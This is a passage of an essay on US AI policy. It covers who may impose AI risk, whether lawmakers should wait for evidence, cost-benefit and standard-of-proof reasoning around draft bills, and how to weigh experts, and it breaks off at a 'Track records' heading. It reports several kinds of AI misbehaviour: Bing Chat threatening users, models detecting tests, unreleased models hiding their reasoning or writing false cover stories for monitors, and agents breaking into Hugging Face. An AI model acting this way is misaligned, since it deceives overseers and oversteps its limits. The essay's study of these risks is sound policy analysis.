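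Another defence is that strong concern should count for more than mild preference. Suppose 60 people would each gain $10 from a new road and 40 would each lose $1,000. A simple majority vote would approve the road, though it would cost the group $39,400 overall. Democracies partly allow for this by letting people who care more do more, such as writing letters and attending hearings.

With extinction, though, the people who care most don't have more to lose than anyone else. A safety researcher and a truck driver who never thinks about AI would both die. The researcher cares more because of a different belief about the risk, and giving that concern extra weight would assume the belief is true. Strong concern is a reason to hear the researcher out, since people who care about a subject often know more about it, but it doesn't entitle anyone to more votes. Others have strong concerns too, including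 patients who hope AI will find a treatment in time.

### The few who impose the risk

The advocates' best reply is that the objection also applies to the companies. A few firms are trying to build superintelligence, and some of their own staff think it might kill everyone. If a small group with contested beliefs should not make decisions for everybody, that applies at least as much to these firms as to people who ask for audits. Philosophers who extend public reason to all coercion include coercion by private actors, although exposing someone to a danger isn't quite the same as coercing them.

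Physicists have faced this problem before. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* calls it "obviously unsatisfactory" for scientists chosen by those in charge of an experiment to decide what risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Even careful scientists may disagree with the public about how much risk is too much. Under the White House accord, AI companies likewise choose the auditors who will assess their controls.

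In air travel, by contrast, passengers choose to board, and regulators rather than airlines set the safety standards. Price and Connelly suggest about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could end the species. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is at least a million times higher. A risk per flight isn't directly comparable to a risk per decade, and Hubinger may well be wrong. But if anyone inside the companies has settled on an acceptable risk, voters had no part in that decision.

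This reply has limits, because every driver imposes some risk on pedestrians, and a rule that required each pedestrian's consent would end driving. So the claim against AI companies is strong only if the risk is well above what people ordinarily tolerate, and nobody can yet establish how large it is. Someone as confident as LeCun will answer that the companies impose no risk. Slowing AI development also exposes people to risk if it delays a cure. Before anyone settles these disputes, people can reasonably demand information about what the companies are building and a public decision about how much risk to allow. That supports disclosure and independent inspection more clearly than it supports a ban.

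It also gives the advocates no special authority, because the right to decide belongs to everyone exposed to the risk, and those people might choose to accept it. Most of them are not American. A catastrophe would affect them too, and some already bear more than their share of AI's present harms, but they have no representation in Congress. Even if every American agreed on a law for frontier models, about 4% of humanity would be deciding for the rest.

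## Should lawmakers wait for stronger evidence?

Nobody can yet say how likely an AI catastrophe is, and many critics conclude that lawmakers should wait until someone can. They appeal to evidence-based policy, the principle that government should act on tested evidence. Hardly anyone rejects this principle, but people disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts, and whether a reporting requirement needs as much as a ban.

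### The case for waiting

An early law may regulate the wrong things, as even some supporters of regulation concede. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. The company had already made this mistake in its own voluntary safety rules, when it wrote a fixed list of requirements for future models. Requirements that mattered little could take up 95% of the effort, while the list omitted some of the largest risks. Congress may need years to correct such a mistake in a statute, while a company can rewrite its own rules in a few weeks.

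SB 1047 might have shown the problem in practice, because it selected models by the cost and computing power of their training. Within months of the veto, developers were making much of their progress by letting models use more computing power while answering. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes this change and adds that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 needed less computing power than earlier models for the same performance. A threshold set in 2024 could therefore have missed some of the models it was supposed to cover.

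Early rules can also burden small firms, because a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small budget. A hypothetical safety report that required $500,000 of staff time would use a tenth of a start-up's $5 million annual budget but a negligible share of Google's. Lawmakers can exempt small firms, as California did with the heaviest duties in SB 53. But a bad rule may be hard to repeal, since auditors earn fees from it and large companies that have paid to comply may welcome it as a barrier to new rivals.

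Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wants lawmakers to leave existing rules alone until they understand the "marginal risks" of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only the information a search engine would, its marginal risk is zero. The test is sensible, and the California report recommends it too. But outsiders often can't apply it, because AI companies hold the necessary information.

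Amodei also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. People can't easily foresee what a new technology will do, which is a reason for lawmakers to wait. But by the time people know, they can't easily control the technology, which is a reason to act sooner.

### The proposal in *Science*

In July 2025 twenty researchers proposed a way to resolve this difficulty. They included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, as well as Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), they argue that policy should use scientific evidence and also help to produce it. Where experts disagree about a risk, they want policymakers to look for ways to get evidence faster. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that policymakers should help scientists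 reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

A 2024 version, by seventeen authors, had put more weight on caution, arguing that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". It also set four milestones: a classification of the risks, research on marginal risk, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint that matches policies to circumstances.

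Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that such milestones are easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to tell when policymakers have reached them. They note that a database of AI risks that arguably met the first milestone already existed. They worry that opponents of regulation could use such a vague agenda to delay action indefinitely.

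The two camps are closer than this exchange suggests. Even the 2024 version left room for disclosure laws, because a duty to file a report, unlike a ban, is not highly committal. The article in *Science*, published five months after the criticism, treats producing evidence as a task for government.

### Tobacco, oil and the demand for proof

Casper and colleagues base much of their case on industries that used calls for more research to delay regulation. The California report covers the same history in more detail. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies had confirmed the harm in their own research but paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Congress first required a warning in 1966, a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health",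 and weak federal rules then overrode stronger state efforts.

Oil companies behaved similarly. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later made global warming projections, 63–83% of which proved accurate, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

Casper and colleagues quote three calls for more evidence and ask readers to guess who made them. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a letter that Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote about SB 1047. The three sound alike, but someone who doubted a danger that later proved imaginary would have used the same words, so the resemblance doesn't show that Lofgren was wrong.

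Tobacco is a useful parallel to AI mainly because outsiders had to rely on the companies to learn how dangerous the products were. The tobacco companies' wrongdoing is a weaker parallel. They had the evidence and hid it, while several AI executives have warned the public about their own products. The California report says that it does not attribute the tobacco and oil companies' motives to AI executives.

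A demand for proof causes delay when the people who hold the evidence profit from inaction. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and later broke with the company, overstated this when he said that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". Drug regulators demand proof and usually get it, because a manufacturer can't sell a new drug until it has run the trials.

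Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 2024 proposal's seventeen authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. A later note said that several authors had other affiliations but did not name those affiliations. Readers should have been told about these ties, just as they should be told who funds a think tank that warns about extinction.

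### What companies don't disclose

In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company corrected the behaviour but never published a report on what had caused it. Nobody was hurt, but researchers lost a chance to learn how a large company came to release such a product.

Companies have a legal reason to avoid recording dangers, since the records can be used against them in court. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website's warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help someone who sues the company. They also cite a 1981 case that Ford lost after discussing a risk in internal documents. Without a legal duty to investigate and record dangers, companies may never produce the evidence that critics ask for.

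Even honest research can be lopsided, because some harms are easier to test for than others. It is easy to test whether a chatbot insults a group of people, but much harder to find out whether it subtly favours some job applicants over others. Past success is also weak evidence about rare failures. The space shuttle *Challenger* had completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers' warnings had carried less weight because of that record.

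### Fifteen ways to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues' main proposal depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules supply the missing evidence.

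They propose 15 goals for such rules. The first is a government institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems. The next nine would require developers of frontier models to:

- register their systems with the government
- describe each system's intended uses and basic features
- assess its risks themselves
- have an independent body assess them too
- explain how they will reduce the risks
- monitor the system after release
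- document their security measures
- document the computing power they use
- document whether and how they can shut the system down

Governments would then publish redacted copies of these documents and give regulators the full text. Courts could compare a company's records with those of its competitors. The last three goals are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents promptly.

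Casper and colleagues found that in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals and the United States met one, which was to have a government institute. No country they looked at let courts compare companies' records. California's SB 53 has since met several of the goals, but not the one for independent assessment.

Casper and colleagues answer the objection that 15 duties would burden developers by saying that the largest companies have already promised to carry out the hardest ones. That is fair for Google, but less so for a small company that has just crossed the threshold. They dismiss the burden of some extra paperwork as "practically negligible", yet Amodei's experience suggests that paperwork can draw a safety team away from more important work.

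Another objection is that disclosure may eventually lead to bans. Casper and colleagues reply that this could happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. Their reply is convincing but incomplete. Many reports together can frighten people if nobody puts the incidents in proportion, so it matters that someone competent reads them.

They also call their goals "fully risk-agnostic", meaning that they don't depend on any particular view of which dangers matter. A real law can't be risk-agnostic, because someone has to decide which incidents are serious enough to report and which risks an assessor should test for. SB 53, for example, defines catastrophe in a way that leaves out other harms. Process rules commit a government to less than bans do, but choosing what to measure is still a political decision.

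### Evidence before harm

Governor Newsom asked for the California report when he vetoed SB 1047. Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the work, which appeared in June 2025. The report takes no position on any particular bill, but it argues that evidence includes more than harm that has already happened. It also counts comparisons with past technologies, modelling and simulation, and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great harm.

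Predictions about AI have less support than the nuclear example suggests, because they don't rest on a tested theory. The report acknowledges that the science of evaluating AI is immature. But adversarial tests don't need a complete theory. If testers find that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, they have evidence of a danger before anyone falls ill.

Evidence of this kind was accumulating while the report was being drafted. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Researchers found that models can often detect when they are being tested, so a good result may be misleading. The report called for more disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harms. Three months later, California adopted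 parts of these recommendations in SB 53.

The report uses the internet as its historical example in favor of acting early. Researchers had warned about the internet's weak security since the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines online, and it disabled or infected 5–10% of them within a day. By then the weaknesses were built into the network and were far harder to fix. This is good evidence that early designs persist, but so do early laws. A strict security law in 1980 might have produced a safer internet or a much smaller one, and we can't tell which from this example.

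The 2025 International AI Safety Report, in which nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed the research, named this problem the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". The 2026 edition describes the same dilemma, in which AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks emerges slowly.

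In 2025 the experts treated scams, bias and privacy violations as established harms, and described the evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as unclear but growing. The evidence on hacking has since improved. Amodei says that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, proved "beyond doubt" that AI matters for national security. Epoch AI's more measured review of the public evidence found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear gain in finding them. Either way, lawmakers who had waited for evidence about hacking got some before a catastrophe. That may not happen with biological weapons, because a pandemic might itself be the first conclusive evidence that AI can help someone cause one.

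### What a modest belief supports

The earlier comparison of an audit rule with a ban follows a general formula. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster if government does nothing, *r* the share of that chance that the rule removes, *L* the loss if the disaster happens, and *C* the cost of the rule. The rule is worth its cost when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*).

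In this invented example, the disaster would cost $10 trillion. A disclosure rule costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of it by a tenth, because outsiders spot some problems in time. A pause costs $500 billion and halves the chance.

| | Cost (*C*) | Share of the chance removed (*r*) | Worth its cost if *p* is above | Expected saving at *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | $1 billion | 0.1 | 0.1% | $10 billion |
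| Pause | $500 billion | 0.5 | 10% | $50 billion |

A senator who puts *p* at 1% can think the advocates' fears are greatly exaggerated and still support the disclosure rule, because it saves ten times what it costs. The case for such rules therefore doesn't depend on doom being likely, and critics who dispute only that belief leave the case intact.

Critics can challenge *r* instead. If companies file reports that nobody reads, the disclosure rule might remove a thousandth of the chance rather than a tenth. It would then be worthwhile only if the chance were above 10%, the same threshold as for the pause. This is a serious possibility. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. A law that requires only what companies would have done anyway doesn't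 remove much risk, though it may still stop them from quietly dropping their precautions when competition gets harder.

### When waiting pays

The formula compares only acting now with never acting, but a lawmaker can also wait and decide later. Economists have long recognised that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when better information is coming.

Suppose a second senator puts *p* at 12%. By her estimate, the pause is worth $600 billion and costs $500 billion, a net gain of $100 billion. But she also expects to learn within a year whether the true chance is 24% or zero, and thinks the two are equally likely. If she waits and the chance is zero, she skips the pause and avoids its cost. If it is 24%, the pause brings a net gain of $700 billion. Waiting is therefore worth $350 billion on average, more than three times as much as acting now. So a person can think a pause is worthwhile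 today and still have good reason to delay it.

The result changes if some of the harm can't be undone. Suppose that during the year a developer releases a dangerous model that anyone can copy, so that a later pause would remove only a quarter of the chance instead of half. If the chance is 24%, the pause now gains only $100 billion, and waiting is worth $50 billion on average, half as much as acting at once. Waiting is now the worse choice because a later pause would be half as effective, even though the senator's estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

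The case for waiting also depends on someone producing the evidence. Suppose a good disclosure regime would give the senator who puts *p* at 1% a 4% chance of discovering that the real figure is 20%. She would then support a pause, with a net gain of $500 billion. A 4% chance of that gain is worth $20 billion to her today, twenty times the cost of the disclosure rule, even if the published reports never directly prevent an accident. So people who want to wait for evidence have an unusually good reason to support disclosure.

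These calculations leave out that a pause is also partly irreversible. Researchers may move abroad, and a rival country may take a permanent lead. Lawmakers have to ask whether pausing or not pausing would be the harder mistake to correct, and a short pause is easier to end than a long one.

### Vast losses and tiny probabilities

The formula fails when *L* is large enough, as it is for people who count everyone who might ever live. If there are 10^14 future people and each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use to assess safety rules, *L* is 10^21 dollars. The pause in the example is then worthwhile if the chance of extinction is above one in a billion, and a larger future population would lower that threshold further.

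The philosopher Nick Bostrom tells a story about this kind of reasoning in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal hardly believes him, but the mugger can raise the promised reward until it outweighs the doubt, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the willingness to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough one.

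One proposal is to ignore very small chances. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero. That rule would justify refusing the mugger, but any such threshold is arbitrary, and people can get under it by dividing a risk into parts. If a thousand laboratories each run a one-in-20,000 risk of disaster, each may ignore its own risk, yet the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 5%.

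A second proposal is to cap *L*, so that beyond some point further losses add almost nothing. This also stops the mugger, but it implies that once an outcome is bad enough, it barely matters whether many more people die. Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that avoiding fanaticism has consequences even harder to accept than fanaticism. Philosophers have not settled the question.

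As a more practical limit, lawmakers can leave out people who may never exist, which public reason may require anyway, and ask for some evidence that a measure would work. But leaving out future people does not remove the difficulty. At $10 million a life, the deaths of the 8 billion people now alive would be an $80,000 trillion loss, and the pause would be worthwhile at a one-in-80,000 chance. The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% is about 300 times higher than that.

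This is awkward for critics who oppose a pause only because they think extinction is unlikely. They have a better argument about *r*, because no one knows whether a pause would halve the chance of extinction. If only one country paused, another with weaker safeguards might build the dangerous system first, and the pause would then barely reduce the chance of extinction, or even increase it. When *r* is zero or negative, no value of *p* or *L* can justify the pause. The same point answers the mugger's political counterpart, an advocate who talks about the size of the catastrophe but never explains how the proposed law would prevent it.

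### Precaution on both sides

Advocates of early action often cite the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of proof is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. It applies to "serious or irreversible damage" and covers only "cost-effective measures", so a disclosure rule would easily meet its terms. Stronger versions would require makers to prove a product safe before selling it.

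Critics of AI regulation often cite Cass Sunstein's work on availability cascades. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle. He argues that regulating and not regulating both create risks, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids both. People think the principle favors one choice only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. Strict rules on new drugs, for example, protect patients from bad ones, but they also mean that some people die waiting for a good one to be approved.

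Sunstein's objection increases *C* in the formula. Suppose the pause delayed by a year a treatment that would have saved 100,000 people. At $10 million a life, this would add $1 trillion to the cost of the pause, so the pause would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 30% instead of 10%. A fair calculation also has to allow for the chance that the treatment never comes. Otherwise, promises of miracle cures could justify anything, just as threats of extinction could.

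The objection is much weaker against disclosure rules, because a company can publish a safety report without stopping its work on medicine. Sunstein still accepts a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes, as long as regulators count the costs and the new risks that their precautions create. On that view, precaution gives lawmakers a reason to act on serious possibilities before they have proof, but not to choose the most drastic measure available.

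### How much proof a court would need

Lawmakers who act on uncertain evidence still have to specify how much evidence is enough. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which *Politico* published on 16 October 2026, shows how much the wording matters. The bill puts a framework from Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* into legal language. That document, which the company released with Amodei's essay, included government authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments".

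The draft lets the government use that authority only in narrow cases. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk must be foreseeable and imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

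According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would rule "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it.

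Calvin's objection matters because the right standard of proof depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose, again with invented figures, that wrongly blocking a safe model costs $5 billion and failing to block a dangerous one costs $500 billion. To minimize expected losses, a court would block the model whenever the chance that it was dangerous exceeded 5 ÷ (5 + 500), or about 1%. Most civil cases require a claim to be more likely true than not, which makes sense when the two mistakes are about equally bad. A court that applied that standard here would allow a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous.

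But if the disaster would cost only $1 billion, the bottom of the draft's range, the court should be about 83% sure before it blocks the model. No single level of certainty suits both cases, so a better law would require less proof as the possible harm grows.

The risk must also be imminent, which makes the standard harder to meet. A model that might escape its developer's control within the next year could be very dangerous without being an imminent danger on the day of the hearing. The department might also struggle to collect its evidence. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves and take payment from the company they examined, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act,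 the oversight bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would set standards for evaluators and make it easier to block a model.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the company's draft bill. Cimino said that the thresholds came from California law, and that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse but the bar for using it must not be so high "that the power never gets used when it's needed". He promised to revise the wording on state laws and said it was probably time to look at the thresholds again.

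Anthropic would benefit from a high standard of proof, but the fear of abuse is reasonable. If officials could block any model that had a 1% chance of being dangerous, they could probably find grounds to block every frontier model, and might start with models from companies they disliked. The Trump administration had already barred Anthropic from federal agencies. A high standard of proof makes it harder for officials to block a model, whether they are acting out of hostility to the company or because the model is dangerous.

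Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, replies that some of these mistakes can't be undone, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. Cimino had compared the draft to emergency powers over workplace safety, and Mowshowitz points out that under those powers officials can get a temporary order without notifying the employer. Congress could copy that arrangement by letting a court halt a model for a few days on limited evidence and requiring much stronger proof for a longer ban. A mistaken short halt would cost the company fairly little, and the court could use the time to hear from people who had tested the model.

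## How should lawmakers weigh warnings from experts?

Somebody has to decide which experts to believe, whatever standard of proof Congress writes into a law. Few senators can check a claim about how a frontier model reasons, and the people who can check it disagree with one another.

### When the source of a belief matters

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021) gives an example from public health. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and German scientists were among the first to find that smoking causes cancer. When Western countries considered bans much later, the tobacco industry pointed out that the Nazis had thought of them first, which had no bearing on whether smoking causes cancer.

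The writer C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for a similar habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight to explaining how he came to be so silly. Some talk about "doomers" takes this form.

The origin of a belief is sometimes relevant, though. Klement, in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, describes arguments that a belief is probably true because its truth best explains why people hold it. For example, if twenty neighbours who haven't spoken to each other all report smoke, there is probably a fire. Klement adds that people can refute such arguments by offering a different explanation of the belief, such as that all twenty heard about the smoke from the same boy. So David Sacks's charge that donors paid to spread the fear of AI is a fair reply to someone who argues that AI must be dangerous because so many people think so, but not to someone who cites what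 OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

Anyone who relies on testimony also needs to know about the witness. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes shut while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that can help a layperson choose between rival experts: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks laypeople can sometimes make a justified choice this way, but calls their situation "often daunting". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, expressing doubt that such methods reliably lead people to better justified judgments. Lawmakers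 are at least better placed than the jurors Goldman discusses, who can't leave the courtroom to look up a witness's past.

### Arguments

Goldman calls much of what experts say "esoteric", meaning that a layperson can't tell whether it is true. A senator can't judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached an answer, but she can notice how experts respond to each other. If one has a rebuttal for every point and the other never answers, the first probably knows more. Goldman treats this as a sign, not proof, and warns that a quick, smooth manner is a poor guide because people can learn it.

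By this test, the careful people on both sides do better than the careless ones. When the R Street Institute likened the AI warnings to failed prophecies, it didn't address the reasons Coxon had given for resigning from Anthropic. Londoño's case-by-case reply to Sanders is much better, as is Narayanan and Kapoor's work on forecasting. Among those warning about AI, Evan Hubinger didn't explain how he reached his estimate of the chance of extinction, whereas METR's evaluators explained what they had examined and how far they trusted it.

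### Agreement

Goldman uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to show why a layperson can go wrong by simply siding with the larger group of experts.

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. An expert warns her about it, and she believes this expert is twice as likely to warn about a dangerous model as about a safe one. She should double the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. If two more equally reliable experts reach the same conclusion from separate evidence, she should double the odds twice more, to 8 to 9, or about 47%. But if the other two believe whatever the first one believes, she should stay at 18%, because they would have given the same warning even if the first had been wrong.

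Goldman's example of such copying is a guru with slavish followers. A follower who repeats the guru's opinion only 80% of the time still adds no evidence, as long as he is just as likely to repeat it when it is false as when it is true. A second expert's opinion counts only if she had some chance of catching the first one's mistake. She might have gathered her own evidence, or looked for flaws in the first expert's reasons before agreeing.

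A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose ten experts warn the senator, but nine of them copy the first. Two others, working separately, tell her the model is safe, and each is twice as likely to say this of a safe model as of a dangerous one. Together, the ten warnings only double the odds that the model is dangerous. Each assurance halves those odds, so the chance of danger falls to about 5%. Goldman gives creationism as a real case. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not advise a layperson to believe the creationists, partly because he assumes they depend more on their leaders' opinions than the scientists do.

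Many of the people who warn about AI catastrophe share funders, attend the same meetings and learned the argument from the same few writers, so a thousand signatures on a letter represent far fewer than a thousand independent opinions. The 5% estimate that AI researchers gave when they had barely thought about extinction may partly repeat figures they had heard. But some of the agreement is more independent. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three "godfathers" of AI, became publicly alarmed only around 2023, after decades of building the technology. They know each other well and have surely influenced one another, but both knew enough to reject a bad argument. METR's evaluators examined internal company records that most advocates had never seen. They judged present risk to be low, which shows that they don't simply repeat the most alarmed view.

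The people who dismiss the danger copy each other too. An official who calls it a hoax because the president did isn't offering a second opinion, and a think tank that quotes two sceptical scientists adds at most two, however many reports it publishes. But the best-known sceptical scientists seem to have reached their views separately. Yann LeCun, the third godfather, thinks today's language models are the wrong design for human-level intelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor mainly expect people and institutions to adopt AI slowly, so either argument could be wrong without weakening the other.

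### Credentials

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, so lawmakers can't use credentials to choose between their views. But all three have stronger credentials than most people who argue about AI in public. Eliezer Yudkowsky has no degree and Marc Andreessen is an investor, so a senator should look for better-qualified support before relying on what either says about how AI will develop.

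Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since established members of a field award them to people who have mastered what the field already accepts. If the whole field is wrong, its credentials are worth little. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found little scientific support for the expertise of many highly credentialed mental health professionals.

An award for work on neural networks is also only partly relevant, because whether AI leads to catastrophe depends on companies and governments too, and a computer scientist may know no more about those than a senator does. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. Lawmakers therefore have reason to ask Hinton and LeCun how AI systems work, but to give less weight to either man's forecast for humanity.

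### Interests

Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Analyses funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. This doesn't prove that anyone distorted the results, because companies may have funded analyses only of their more promising drugs. But a doctor who knew nothing else would be right to trust the non-profits' analyses more.

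An interest matters because it affects how likely people are to say something when it is false. Suppose an AI company has a 90% chance of announcing that its new model is dangerous if it is, and a 60% chance if it is safe, because a frightening product sounds like a powerful one. After the announcement, the senator who started at 10% should move only to about 14%. Now suppose an engineer at the company has a 10% chance of resigning in protest if the model is dangerous and a 1% chance if it is safe. If he resigns, she should move from 10% to about 53%. His protest is better evidence because he gives up his salary and probably some shares, so he is much less likely to resign without a reason.

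That calculation assumes she was watching one particular engineer. If a company has 3,000 employees and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of quitting in alarm over a safe model, there is a 95% chance that at least one will quit, and reporters will call that person. A single dramatic resignation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Lawmakers would learn more from how many people leave for this reason and whether that number is rising. People who resign may also gain an audience, a book contract or a job in advocacy.

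Companies have mixed motives for warning about their own products. A warning may impress investors, or lead to rules that their rivals find harder to meet. It may also scare off customers and invite lawsuits. When Anthropic sold shares to the public, Dario Amodei repeated his view that AI companies should slow down. This could have put off buyers, but it was probably less of a sacrifice than it seems, because a company that tells investors about a danger also protects itself if they later sue. Delaying a product is better evidence that a company believes its own warning than a speech is, because the company loses revenue.

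Evan Greer, the director of Fight for the Future, said that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should take them seriously when they call their technology dangerous. Taken literally, this is inconsistent, because a warning from someone nobody can trust is not evidence. The position makes sense if Greer has other reasons to think AI is dangerous, as a long-time campaigner against AI surveillance may well have, or if she thinks billionaires are less likely to lie when the truth might cost them money.

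The people who dismiss the danger deserve the same scrutiny. Andreessen and Sacks invest in AI and would have a motive to play down the risk whether or not it was real, so their reassurance should hardly change a senator's mind. LeCun was working for Meta when he attacked the advocates' donors. Any arguments these men offer still need an answer, because people with a stake in AI can be right about its risks.

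Experts can have a financial or personal interest in keeping their views. Safety researchers get funding because people think AI is dangerous, and engineers at AI companies get paid because investors think it will be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor have written a book that is sceptical of AI and Yudkowsky has written one predicting that it will kill everyone, so all three would find it embarrassing to change sides. Goldman worries most about biases that affect a whole field, because a layperson who asks other experts about the bias will be asking people who share it. For example, researchers who compete for grants may get used to exaggerating how strong their evidence is.

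### Staff who think their own models unsafe

Insiders' testimony has become more important because the most powerful models aren't public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. The most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

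According to Mills, some of the staff think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. There has also been debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Employees at several companies said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people who knew about the unreleased models feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

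These people have better access to the evidence than almost anyone else. Many of them presumably own shares that would lose value if their employer stopped releasing models, though a rumour that a company has a frighteningly powerful secret model may attract investors. But Mills names none of the two dozen, so readers can't check their credentials, interests or records, or tell how many of them saw the test results and how many heard about them from the same few colleagues. "Many employees" could mean fifty people or a thousand.

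Outsiders can check some of the story. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, so it is easy to believe that the hidden models are far stronger. The proof doesn't show whether anyone can control them. Unreleased models also broke into Hugging Face, which is more relevant to that question. The claim about cover stories matters most for safety, but outsiders are least able to check it.

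Neither company denied the report. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company had delayed early training of a recent model to allow for more security. A company would normally deny a damaging story if it could, so the lack of denials makes the report somewhat more credible. A senator has good reason to demand the test results from both companies, but not enough evidence to conclude that nobody can control the models.

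### Track records

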